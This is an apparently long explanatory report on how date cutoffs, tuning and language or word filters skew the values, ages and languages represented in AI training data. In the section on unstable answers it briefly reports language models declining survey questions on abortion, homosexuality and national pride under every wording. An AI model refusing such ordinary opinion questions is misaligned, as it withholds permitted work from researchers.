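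If web text alone caused the skew, models that learned from different text should have different values. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared five models and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to WEIRD countries and BLOOM was furthest away. BLOOM's makers trained it on 46 languages, but the basic version also had no tuning on human ratings, so either difference could explain the result. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that web text explains much. Three Chinese models they tested had learned from a lot of Chinese text but still fell in the self-expressive half. An Arabic-oriented model refused to answer the question about national pride, so it had no position. The test is weak because the Chinese developers also used a great deal of English text, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English.

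Tuning can change a model's values. In supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first, a model learns to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during this stage and found that they changed early and quickly. One Llama model became much more neutral on immigration after training on a set of chatbot conversations, and more favourable after training on a different set of examples. Later training on human preferences usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express the same values. Earlier OpenAI models had written the answers in both example sets, so a developer who removes machine text from the web pages but tunes on such examples reintroduces machine opinions.

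Tuning can also enlarge an imbalance. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained models on examples in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. When the models answered directly, they sided with the majority group at a higher rate than its share of the examples. When they reasoned first, this excess mostly disappeared, but their answers still reflected the imbalance in the examples.

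Untuned models keep more of the range of human opinion. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three untuned models and their tuned versions answer 59 economic questions from a Pew survey while playing members of various groups. The untuned models' answers were closer to people's in every comparison. Differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the untuned models' answers and about twice their real size in the tuned models' answers. But on one of the two measures, the untuned models did better than an equal split among the answers in only 11 of 21 cases, so they reproduce disagreement partly by spreading their answers fairly evenly across the options.

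*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the skew in tuned models to raters from WEIRD countries. InstructGPT does not fit this explanation well, because its raters were predominantly young, college-educated people who were white or Southeast Asian. Their education is a more likely cause than their nationality. The evidence suggests that tuning narrows a model's opinions and moves them towards those of educated liberals, while the poor match with older and very religious Americans begins in the web text. How much each stage adds to the gap between countries is still unclear, because none of these studies compared the same model with many countries both before and after tuning.

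### Unstable answers and national averages

Critics of these studies say a model's answer to a survey question may depend on the wording. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between real countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer to a question about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. In 42% of model-question pairs, the variation from rewording and chance exceeded the variation between models.

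This is a good reason to distrust rankings of individual models. It matters less for the skew they share, because Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise with the differences between models. If twelve models all gave similar Western answers, those differences would be tiny, and even modest noise would exceed them. Santurkar and colleagues also got the same results when they changed the prompt and shuffled the order of the answers, and Jeripity Venkata found a lean towards individualism without using multiple choice. Refusals are harder to deal with. One Llama model declined the questions on abortion and homosexuality under every wording, so the survey has no answers from it on some of the issues where countries differ most.

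A national average can also describe nobody. If half of a country rates a practice 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average perfectly, though nobody gave that answer. Atari's correlations rest on such averages, so they cannot show whether GPT resembles an English-speaking graduate in Addis Ababa more than a farmer two hundred kilometres away. Given who was online, GPT probably does resemble the graduate more.

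Comparing whole distributions of answers solves part of the problem. On Santurkar's score, the model that always answers 3 would get only 0.5. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared such distributions with the World Values Survey in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and concluded that a model skilled in a language does not necessarily reflect its speakers' opinions. But a distribution for a whole country doesn't show which groups the model misses. To find them, an auditor needs survey answers broken down by group, as Santurkar's team had for the United States.

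### What a date cutoff does to the skew

English web text was skewed before any cutoff meant to exclude chatbots. Half of C4's sampled pages were on American servers in 2019, and Santurkar's nine models were trained on text that predates ChatGPT. A cutoff preserves the existing mix of authors without making the average author richer or more American.

Suppose a group makes up 15% of the target population. Its members wrote 2% of the English pages before the cutoff and 6% of the human-written pages since, because many of them got online late. They would have written 4% of the pages in a dataset with equal amounts of old and new human writing, but only 2% in a dataset that stops at the cutoff. Both datasets badly underrepresent the group, and the cutoff widens the gap.

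Adding new pages without checking who wrote them may not bring those points back. Machines write or help write a third or more of new English pages, and if their output leans the way Jeripity Venkata's advice did, it adds to the skew while the new writers reduce it. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to repeat Dodge's audit on a recent crawl and separate the human-written pages from the rest.

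Ratings have the same problem. A developer who accepts only ratings from before ChatGPT, to be sure no rater consulted it, is limited to the raters companies hired at the time. Almost none of InstructGPT's raters were over 65.

A cutoff also limits a dataset to what people had written about one another by then. Jeripity Venkata suspects that the models misjudged Japan because their training text describes a more traditional and group-minded country than recent surveys do. The study did not test this. If the explanation is right, a dataset that ends in 2022 will keep describing that older Japan, however much Japanese opinion changes.

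## Checking which age groups a date cutoff removes

Anyone who turned 18 after 30 November 2022 was born after 30 November 2004, so pre-AI text contains nothing they wrote as adults. In December 2026 this group includes everyone aged 18 to 21, and its oldest members turn 22 that month. Because the cutoff is fixed, the missing age range widens by a year every year. By December 2030 it will be 18 to 25.

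Some of these people posted online as teenagers. A 16-year-old's forum posts are evidence about 16-year-olds, but not about what the same person thinks after a first job or a first vote.

The age groups just above the cutoff are thinly represented because they had little time to write before it. The table uses people born on 30 November and counts their adult years starting in 1995, about when the web began to reach ordinary homes.

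| Year of birth | Age at the cutoff | Age in late 2026 | Adult years online before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 57 | 61 | 27 |
| 1985 | 37 | 41 | 19 |
| 1995 | 27 | 31 | 9 |
| 2000 | 22 | 26 | 4 |
| 2004 | 18 | 22 | 0 |
| 2008 | 14 | 18 | 0 |

If people born in 1985 and in 2000 wrote the same amount each year, the older group would have written nearly five times as much in adulthood before the cutoff.

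The missing ages barely change an average over all adults. If every year of age from 18 to 79 holds the same number of people, the four missing years are about 6.5% of adults, and by the coverage-bias formula a 20-point difference of opinion moves the average by only 1.3 points. The share is larger in countries with young populations, and the error is far larger in anything a model writes about young adults. The usual survey band of 18 to 29 also hides the gap. A third of its ages are missing in December 2026 and all of them will be by December 2034, but until then the band still includes people in their late twenties. An auditor should therefore count authors by year of birth and record how old each was when writing.

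### Where young people express themselves

Young people who were already adults in 2022 had also moved much of their expression to places a web crawler cannot reach. A crawler downloads pages that anyone can open, so it collects nothing from private chats, little from apps that show posts only to people who log in, and no speech from a video unless the page includes a transcript.

In spring 2022, about seven months before the cutoff, 95% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used YouTube and 67% used TikTok, but only 14% used Reddit, where most discussion is public text (Pew Research Center, 2025). *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that the share of teenagers using Twitter, now X, fell from 33% in 2014–15 to 23% in 2022 and 16% in autumn 2025. In autumn 2025, 55% used Snapchat, which people use mainly for private messages.

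Social media use also varies by age among adults. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 use TikTok every day, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. For YouTube the shares are 66% and 27%. The gap is much smaller for Facebook, at 49% and 45%.

These surveys count users in one country, and most users post little, so an auditor cannot use them to determine how much text each age group left in a crawl. Adults under 30 use Reddit more than older adults do, but its users do not represent young people well. In 2025, 21% of teenage boys used it, compared with 12% of teenage girls. Among adults, about 40% of graduates used it, compared with 15% of people with no more than a high school education. A developer who reweighted Reddit posts to make up for missing young people would mostly add posts by young men and graduates.

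Even full access to the apps might yield little explicit politics. In Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026), 87% to 96% of teenage users, depending on the platform, gave entertainment as a reason for using it, and 19% to 29% gave keeping up with politics. But value data also needs everyday moral judgements, such as those in arguments among friends about who treated whom badly, which now tend to happen in group chats. Transcribing public videos from before the cutoff would recover the views of the people who made them, who are few compared with viewers. Laws that require platforms to check ages may put still more content behind logins.

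### Age, period and cohort effects

Whether older text can replace the missing writing of today's young people depends on why young and old people differ. An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, such as becoming more cautious after having children. If age effects were the only cause, people who are 20 in 2026 would think like people who were 20 in 2010, and a developer could use what 20-year-olds wrote in 2010. The dataset would need to include each author's age at the time of writing, which few web pages give.

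A period effect is a change that reaches everyone at about the same time, as a war or pandemic can. If period effects were the only cause of change, old text would be equally out of date for every age group, and new text from 50-year-olds would update the data as well as new text from 20-year-olds.

A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, usually because they grew up under different conditions. If cohort effects were the only cause of differences between age groups, no writing by other cohorts from any date could replace the missing cohort's writing. Old text by older people would still be a good record of what those people think now.

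Surveys cannot fully separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year, because a person's age is the survey year minus their birth year. Suppose that in 2006, 60% of 20-year-olds and 50% of 40-year-olds approve of something, and in 2026, 70% of 20-year-olds and 60% of 40-year-olds do. One explanation is that nobody changes their mind and each cohort is half a point more favourable than the one born a year earlier. Another is that birth year has no effect, ageing lowers approval by half a point a year, and approval at every age rises by half a point each calendar year. Both fit all four numbers, and more surveys would not show which is right as long as the trends stayed straight. It would take a bend in the trend, such as a sudden jump at every age in one year, or an outside reason to rule out one of the causes.

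Under either explanation, using the 20-year-olds of 2006 in place of those of 2026 gives an answer 10 points too low. A developer could correct for this by extending the trend, but that assumes the trend holds for people who came of age with chatbots.

A single survey is weaker still, because it cannot show a trend. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that younger British adults were more worried about language models. The odds of being concerned fell by 12% with each decade of age, so a 60-year-old had about 0.6 times the odds of a 20-year-old with the same sex, education, politics and habit of using the models. Regular users were much less concerned, so if young people use the models more, the difference between ages is probably smaller before adjusting for use. The result is still a reason not to fill the gap by intuition, which would suggest that young people worry less about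 new technology. It cannot show whether today's 20-year-olds will become less worried as they get older.

### Changed minds and new generations

National opinion can change because people change their minds or because new adults replace those who die. Replacement is slow: with equal numbers at each age from 18 to 79, about 1.6% of adults enter and leave each year. If the newcomers were 30 points more favourable to something than the people they replaced, the national figure would rise by about half a point a year, or 5 points a decade. A faster rise means people are changing their minds.

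In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) studied how often people change their minds. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans that interviewed some people three times between 2006 and 2014. A woman might oppose a policy in her first interview and support it in her second. If she has changed her mind for good, her third answer should match the second. If she has a settled view and her second answer was a passing departure, her third is as likely to match the first answer as the second. Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour and found a complicated pattern, somewhat closer to settled views than to lasting changes.

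This result favours cohort replacement as a source of change, but it does not measure how much of any national trend replacement explains. The result could also reflect people with no real opinion, who make up an answer each time and so show no lasting change either. Kiley's thesis, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, uses 544 questions from ten sets of repeated interviews to examine which answers reflect durable opinions and which people make up on the spot.

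A short study can also miss change, since three interviews over about four years will catch few marriages, bereavements or changes of career. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and argues that early experience has a lasting influence but that people can go on changing, particularly after major events. On both accounts early influences last, so a missing cohort probably differs from its elders in ways that won't disappear just because its members get older.

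### Whether models answer like the young or the old

Santurkar and colleagues found that language models were a poor match with people over 65. Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) later ran the most direct test by age in *The Generation Gap*. They asked six models of the GPT-3.5 generation questions from the World Values Survey, wording each question eight ways. For each of 13 subjects, such as religious values, they reduced the answers of each model and age band to a point in a three-dimensional space, measured the distance from the model to each of the six age bands, and ranked the bands from nearest to furthest.

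In the United States and China, the models were generally closer to younger people, though not on happiness and well-being. The tilt was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria. Telling ChatGPT to answer as an American of a given age brought it no closer to that age group on eight of the 13 subjects. However, ranking age groups by their distance from the model can exaggerate the tilt. If the distances for the six groups, from youngest to oldest, were 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5, the ranking would show the strongest possible tilt to the young, even though the model was about equally far from every group.

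Tests since then have mostly asked models to play people of a stated age. In *SocioBench* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced answers about citizenship with 44% accuracy for respondents aged 18 to 25 and 46% for those over 65. For answers about the environment, the figures were 38.0% and 37.6%. Accuracy was low at every age and hardly differed between age groups.

*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compares language models' answers with a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden that scores loneliness from 3 to 9. In every country, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than those over 65, by 0.89 to 1.30 points. When asked to answer as one person of a given age and country, Mistral Small 4 made the older group lonelier in three of the four countries under every prompt wording, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in two. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash got the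 order right in all four countries, and it underestimated loneliness in both age groups.

Most of the reversal came from exaggerated loneliness among older people, which fits a common stereotype, although Li and colleagues could not establish the cause. GPT-5.6 Terra did much better when they asked it to estimate how a whole age group would answer. In France it estimated a gap of 0.95 points, and the real gap was 1.00. The survey was public before the test, so its results may have been in the model's training data.

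Models are no better at reproducing other group differences. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave six models 640 invented personas and eight public issues. The models got the direction of differences between demographic groups right in 29 to 51 of 110 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 55 expected by chance. A developer who asks a model to impersonate the missing 20-year-olds would therefore add errors as well as machine text to the data.

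Models seem to reflect recent opinion to some extent. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three successive waves of the World Values Survey on 75 shared questions, in countries the models matched reasonably well. Both models were closest to the latest wave, and the researchers suggest present-day raters may be one reason.

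But that wave ran mainly from 2017 to 2022. The Pew polls in Santurkar's study also predate ChatGPT, and the loneliness survey took place in November and December 2022. The youngest respondents in all three were born in about 2004, so these tests include almost nobody from the cohort the cutoff removes. In *The Generation Gap*, the "young" are people born between roughly 1992 and 2004. If generational differences last, a model that keeps those people's views will match people in their thirties and early forties by 2036.

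### Whether the gap can wait

If moral views are largely settled by the early twenties, a developer seems to lose little by leaving out the youngest adults for now. Their opinions at 30 would be much the same as at 20, so a survey could collect them then. In the meantime, leaving them out has only a small effect on the average of all adults.

But the more firmly each cohort keeps its outlook, the less older people's writing can stand in for the younger people's writing that a cutoff removes. Waiting helps only a developer who plans to add new writing or survey answers later, since a dataset with a fixed cutoff will never include them.

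A date cutoff is a problem for a developer who wants the training data to represent the model's users. Pew found in autumn 2025 that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. A model trained only on pre-AI text would advise them based on what older people wrote as teenagers.

Waiting to collect survey answers is safer than waiting to collect text. A 30-year-old can accurately report a settled opinion on euthanasia, but not the doubts and half-formed arguments they had at 19, because people's memories of what they used to think are unreliable. If the long-panel evidence is right that views keep changing, even the opinion they report at 30 may differ from the one they held at 19. A small, inexpensive annual survey of 18- to 21-year-olds would preserve their answers, but their writing is harder to replace. For people born in 1985, a developer can compare writing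 from before and after chatbots, but people born after November 2004 have no adult writing from before chatbots.

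## Checking which languages a date cutoff removes

People who came online late, like people born late, had little time to write online before November 2022. Some languages have a much larger share of speakers who came online late than others, so a date cutoff also changes the mix of languages in a dataset.

### Languages of the web, its users and its chatbots

The table compares seven languages. The numbers of speakers and the shares of web pages come from *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) by Lai, Ngo and colleagues, who used Common Crawl's snapshot from autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The other two columns come from *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) by Zahra, Sk. and Chung, who compared estimates of internet users' languages with a sample of 600 chatbot conversations.

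| Language | Speakers (millions) | Web pages, autumn 2022 | Internet users (estimate) | Sampled conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,450 | 46% | 25.9% | 76.3% |
| Chinese | 1,120 | 5% | 19.4% | 1.8% |
| Hindi | 600 | 0.2% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Spanish | 550 | 4% | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| Arabic | 270 | 0.7% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 0.8% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| German | 130 | 6% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

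Hindi has about 40% as many speakers as English, but the snapshot contained roughly 290 English pages for every Hindi one. German has the fewest speakers of any language in the table but the second most pages, after English.

The user shares are the least reliable column. Zahra and colleagues credit them to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, but ITU's headline statistics break users down by country, income, age and sex, not by language. The figures for English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian match a 2020 table from a private website, Internet World Stats. If they come from that table, they are six years old and count each person under only one language.

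The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million exchanges that people had with chatbots on a research website in 2023. Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian each appeared once in the sample of 600. One case in 600 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.9%, which is still far below each language's estimated share of users. Some Hindi speakers probably typed in English because the chatbots of 2023 were much better at it, and a research website mostly attracted technical people. A developer who replaced lost web text with users' conversations would get a dataset even more dominated by English than the web is.

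### Where people have come online since 2022

The share of the world's population using the internet passed a quarter in 2009 and half in 2019, according to the ITU figures in ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026). ITU (2026) now puts it at 76%, or 6.3 billion people. Roughly a third of today's users therefore came online after 2019 and had at most three years to write anything before the cutoff.

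ITU (2025) estimated that the online population grew by more than 240 million in 2025, and the latest figures imply about 200 million more in 2026. At that pace, 800 million to a billion people have come online since the end of 2022. Subtracting ITU's original estimate for 2022 from its current total would exaggerate the growth, because ITU often revises its past estimates upwards. For example, it has raised its 2025 total from 6 billion to 6.1 billion.

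In high-income countries, 93% of people are online, so most of the growth must have come from middle-income and low-income countries. Most of the two billion people still offline live in those countries too. In low-income countries, 32% of people are online. Worldwide, 82% of city dwellers use the internet, compared with 63% of rural people.

The press release gives no figures by language, so an auditor has to estimate them. One way is to multiply each country's growth in users by the share of its people who speak each language, according to the census. This assumes that speakers of every language came online at the same rate. Cities usually connect first, though, and people in the countryside often speak other languages, so the estimate will usually be too high for the capital's language and too low for the others.

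Newcomers may also write less than earlier users did. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, compared with a median of 1.2% worldwide.

### Why a fixed date removes more from late-connected languages

Suppose the cutoff is the end of 2022. Everyone who writes online in language A started at the end of 2006, while the number of people writing in language B rose steadily from zero at the end of 2014. Every writer produces the same amount each year. By the end of 2026, A has 20 years of text, 16 of them from before the cutoff, so its retention rate is 80%. B has 12 years of text, 8 of them from before the cutoff. Because its number of writers grew steadily, its total text grew with the square of the time elapsed, so its retention rate is (8/12)², or about 44%. The ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.56.

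The ratio falls as long as B keeps growing. If B keeps growing at the same pace until the end of 2030, the cutoff will keep 67% of A's text and 25% of B's. These figures count only text written by people, but the cutoff will also remove machine-written text in both languages.

The text that remains in B is also less typical of its speakers. When a language's speakers get internet access late, the first to write online in it tend to live in cities, have more schooling or have emigrated, and farmers and their children follow later.

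Such losses can harm a small language more than a large one. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) list the text they used to train a model for 34 European languages. English had 397 billion tokens, Irish 0.3 billion, and Latgalian, a language of eastern Latvia, about 0.01 billion, roughly the length of 50 novels. The researchers repeated the text of small languages up to two and a half times during training, which can teach a model more grammar but adds no new opinions.

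Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it has little usable digital text, however many people speak it. Hausa is usually in this category, although about 80 million people speak it, mainly in Nigeria and Niger.

### Safety data in Hausa and Swahili

Safety datasets, in which people label text as hateful, threatening or harmless, record moral judgements more directly than web pages do. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) reviewed 20 such datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. They assessed each language in a dataset separately, because a dataset that covers 14 languages well on average may have only a few hundred machine-translated sentences in one of them.

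All seven Hausa entries in the review come from papers published after 2022, as do nine of the ten Swahili entries and seven of the eight French ones. A cutoff by publication date would leave one Swahili dataset, XTREMESPEECH. Its raters agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and about 8% of its text is purely Swahili. Applying the cutoff to the dates of the posts instead would keep some older tweets, but not necessarily the judgements people made about them.

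Even without a cutoff, little data is available. Native Hausa data, meaning text that people wrote in Hausa, covers only hate speech and harassment. Nearly all the native data in Hausa and Swahili comes from Twitter, so it represents only the few speakers who post there. Four of the Swahili datasets partly reuse the same tweets, and one advertised as having 101,014 items merges three earlier collections. Another project used the same system to translate English material into both languages. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93 for translation quality. The Hausa versions scored 66, below the makers' own minimum of 70, but the makers released them anyway.

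Onuoha and colleagues expected the gaps to be larger for languages with fewer resources, but they give two counterexamples. Neither Hausa nor Swahili has any native data on self-harm or sexual content, although Swahili has more resources. PolygloToxicityPrompts, a large French dataset of real web text, contains no human judgements of harm, only scores from an automatic tool.

The first counterexample is weaker than it looks because the review's own overview lists French as having native data on both subjects. The result therefore also fits the idea that nobody collects such data until a language has a certain minimum of resources. The second matters more for value data, because a model trained on those scores learns a program's estimate of what offends French people. A third exception is that Swahili has native data on misinformation, because researchers studied an election, while the French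 datasets have only translations. Local researchers' interests evidently matter as well as the amount of text. The review covers three languages, had one person grade each entry and did not search systematically, so its pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### Machine translation before ChatGPT

A November 2022 cutoff excludes chatbot text but not earlier machine translations. Google Translate launched in 2006 and added Swahili in 2009 and Hausa in 2013, after which anyone could use it to publish pages in those languages without being able to read them.

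In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had people read samples from 205 collections of web text, each supposedly in one language or language pair. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues report in *Common Corpus* (2026) that many of these collections held less than 50% usable text and 15 held none. Some of the bad text was in the wrong language, and all of it was online before ChatGPT was released.

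Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for machine translation in web crawls that predate ChatGPT. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web Is Machine Translated*, they gathered 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages and matched those that were translations of one another. More than half had versions in at least three languages. The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse the translations were, which suggests that machines had made them. In low-resource languages, such sentences made up a large part of all the web text the team had.

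This evidence is indirect because the team inferred machine translation from the poor quality of the text. But poor human translators are unlikely to have worked in eight languages at once on that scale. Thompson and colleagues also found more conversation and opinion among sentences with versions in many languages than among those with versions in only two. Duplicating opinions is especially harmful in value data, because one person's opinion appears in eight languages and looks like agreement among eight peoples.

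People, as well as machines, produce bad text in small languages. In 2020 a Reddit user showed that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on the Scots edition of Wikipedia, largely by replacing English words with words from an online dictionary. A 2022 cutoff would keep any copies of those articles, and their author would pass an identity check. A single contributor can distort other datasets too. Zahra and colleagues found that 117 of the 128 questions about Colombia in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge, are about when a municipality was founded, and they traced those questions to one person.

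Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025. The volunteers know the editions well, but their figures are estimates rather than counts and do not show how many of the articles predate the cutoff.

The magazine gives clearer dates for the Greenlandic edition. Kenneth Wehr, who took over the edition in about 2021, deleted almost everything in it because people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles. Machine-translated articles kept arriving, and in 2025 he asked Wikipedia to close the edition. Its language committee agreed. A developer who uses an old copy of Wikipedia to avoid chatbot text may therefore get the articles that Wehr removed. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, points out that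 some people who add such pages want to help a language but cannot judge whether their text is correct.

Chatbots have since made it cheaper to produce machine-written text in low-resource languages. For *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) had two chatbots write in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of about two million people in Benin, to produce text that language researchers could use. One of them, GPT-4o Mini, wrote 23,192 usable words of Hausa and 8,574 of Fongbe for less than ten cents. Even if all ten cents had gone on Fongbe, ten million words would cost about $120. Only programs checked the output, and they classed 53% of GPT-4o Mini's Fongbe texts as Fongbe. Adjovi and colleagues publish the text labelled as machine-made, but other people with the same tools may not label theirs.

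### Older archives and whose views they hold

Newspapers are the best-dated source because every issue carries a date, and an editor approved the text. They contain arguments about strikes, marriage and politics in the language people used to debate them. But they mostly reflect the views of journalists, owners and readers who wrote letters to the editor. The best-known Hausa newspaper, *Gaskiya Ta Fi Kwabo*, began in 1939 under the British colonial government.

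Hausa also has decades of radio from foreign broadcasters. Adjovi and colleagues attribute its relatively large online presence to the BBC and Voice of America, while Fongbe has very little text of any kind. The broadcasters' scripts reflect the priorities of editors funded by the British and American governments. Recordings of interviews and phone-in programmes are better evidence about ordinary speakers, if someone transcribes them.

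Religious texts cover the most languages. At least part of the Bible exists in thousands of them, and JW300, a dataset of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses, covers about 300. These texts are also translations, though by people, so they express the values of ancient writers or of a church's leadership. If a model's training data in a small language came mainly from JW300, it would include the church's opposition to blood transfusions but very little of what the language's speakers say to one another.

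Public-domain collections solve the dating problem for a few languages. Common Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues built from out-of-copyright and openly licensed text, holds about two trillion tokens. They say they included no machine-translated text. The historical part records each document's year, so a developer can set any cutoff. Many of its books and periodicals date from the 18th and 19th centuries or earlier.

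The corpus from Langlais and colleagues covers a much narrower range of languages than its size suggests. Its cultural material comes only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, and most of it is in European languages, with small amounts of Arabic, Bengali, Persian and Urdu. Copyright normally lasts for decades after an author's death, so the older books are by writers who died long ago, nearly all of them from the minority who could get into print.

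### Choosing a rule for each language

The case for having no cutoff is strongest where most of a language's human-written text is recent. In the example above, removing everything after 2022 deletes more than half of language B's text. Speakers can also spot machine text more easily in a language that chatbots write badly. The risk is that chatbots improve and their output, which costs $120 for ten million words, soon exceeds what people write. AI-text detectors help only if someone has tested them in that language, and researchers have started doing so for a few languages, including Kazakh and Czech.

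A cutoff set before machine translation reached a language removes most of the translated pages that a 2022 cutoff keeps. For Hausa, that might mean the end of 2013. But an early cutoff also removes the largest share of text from the languages with the most bad translations. If the cutoff in the example moves back to the end of 2016, A keeps half its text and B keeps about 3%. An early cutoff therefore suits languages with many years of digitised newspapers, but is of little use for languages written only online.

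Native speakers can judge the text itself instead of its date, so they can remove the Scots articles and keep a genuine post from last week. The smallest languages take the least time to check, which weakens the usual objection that such review is too expensive. At 200 words a minute, one person could read all the Latgalian text in Bergmanis's dataset in about ten working weeks, while the English text would take about 25 million hours.

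For languages between those extremes, reviewers can check one website at a time. Bergmanis and colleagues looked at the 300 most common web domains for each of their languages and removed those full of poor machine translation. If a speaker reads 100 random pages from a site and finds no machine translation, the share of machine-translated pages on that site is probably below 3%. Smaller samples give weaker evidence, such as the 20 pairs of texts that one speaker per language checked in the project that translated safety material into Hausa and Swahili.

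A reviewer, such as a teacher from the capital, may also reject dialect, slang or mixed-language posts as bad writing, even though those may be the only texts by rural or young speakers. Developers should ask reviewers to judge only whether a speaker of the language wrote the page, and have a second reviewer from another region read what the first rejects.

A 2022 cutoff is a reasonable default for English and German, whose speakers were mostly online well before then. For Hausa and Swahili, it makes sense to keep recent text from sites that speakers have checked, and to leave out Wikipedia until speakers have checked it too. For Fongbe, none of the three rules leaves enough text to train on, so the developer will have to pay people to write or record more.

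## Checking what quality and language filters remove

A page that passes a date cutoff must still pass several automatic filters before a model trains on it. Developers usually start by identifying the page's language with a program. They then drop pages that contain banned words and pages that classifiers (programs that have learned to sort text into categories) score as toxic or low quality. They also remove duplicates. Developers used such filters long before ChatGPT, so the filters' mistakes affect pre-AI datasets too.

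### Language identification

A language identifier estimates the probability that a text is in a given language. C4 includes only pages to which a program called langdetect gave at least a 0.99 probability of being in English. Other developers have used a threshold of 0.5 with a different program.

Language identifiers do worst on text unlike the text they learned from, which for many small languages was mostly religious. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight identifiers on web text that native speakers had labelled in 109 languages. It found that earlier tests, which relied on clean text such as professional translations, had overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages. It also notes that one identifier, GlotLID, tends to select religious text from web pages, so a dataset built with it may overstate how religious the language's speakers are. Even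 the new accuracy figures are probably too high, because the team used existing identifiers to find the pages, so the native speakers never saw text that no identifier recognised.

Language identifiers also reject some English from outside the main English-speaking countries. Among the websites that Lucy and colleagues studied, pages from Asia had the lowest English scores, even after adjustment for topic and length. One identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from northern Europe. It removed only about 5% of all pages in that test, so the retention ratio between the two regions was probably still above 0.9. The researchers read paragraphs that the identifiers had not classed as English and found that some were English with foreign names of people, places or products, while others were on pages that used two languages.

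### Mixed-language pages in a dataset from 2021

CC-2021-raw is a dataset of English pages from Common Crawl's late November 2021 snapshot, which its maker meant to contain human-written text from before 2022. According to its description on AlphaNeural, a website that lists AI datasets, the maker ran langdetect on three sampled passages from each page and kept the page only if all three were rated English with a probability of at least 0.95. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *cc 2021 raw*, has no description to confirm this rule, and its sample rows give English probabilities for whole texts, not for the three passages.

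Requiring all three sampled passages to pass the English filter makes rejection much more likely. Suppose a woman in Manila blogs mostly in English, but one passage in five would fail because she quotes her family in Tagalog. If the three passages are independent samples, her page has a 51% chance of passing (0.8³). Similarly, if langdetect wrongly rejects 5% of a Nigerian writer's English passages, the page has an 86% chance of passing (0.95³). The maker of a Tagalog dataset might also reject the Manila blog for containing too much English, which would leave her mix of English and Tagalog out of both datasets.

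Such pages are common outside rich countries. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) found that recent language identifiers did well on clean text but struggled with informal text and text that switches between languages. It calls switching "probably the most realistic" case for low-resource languages.

The rule also lets other languages in. One of the ten sample rows comes from the website of an English school in Brazil. Its text begins with a cookie notice in Portuguese, but langdetect gave the whole text a probability above 0.9999 of being English. Presumably the sampled passages missed the notice or contained enough English to outweigh it.

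### Word blocklists

C4's makers removed every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. This filter could remove a page about breast cancer screening as well as a pornographic one. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step, and used a program trained on tweets to sort pages by the variety of English they most resembled.

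| Variety of English | Removed by the blocklist | Retention ratio to White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 1 |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.99 |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.72 |
| African American | 42% | 0.62 |

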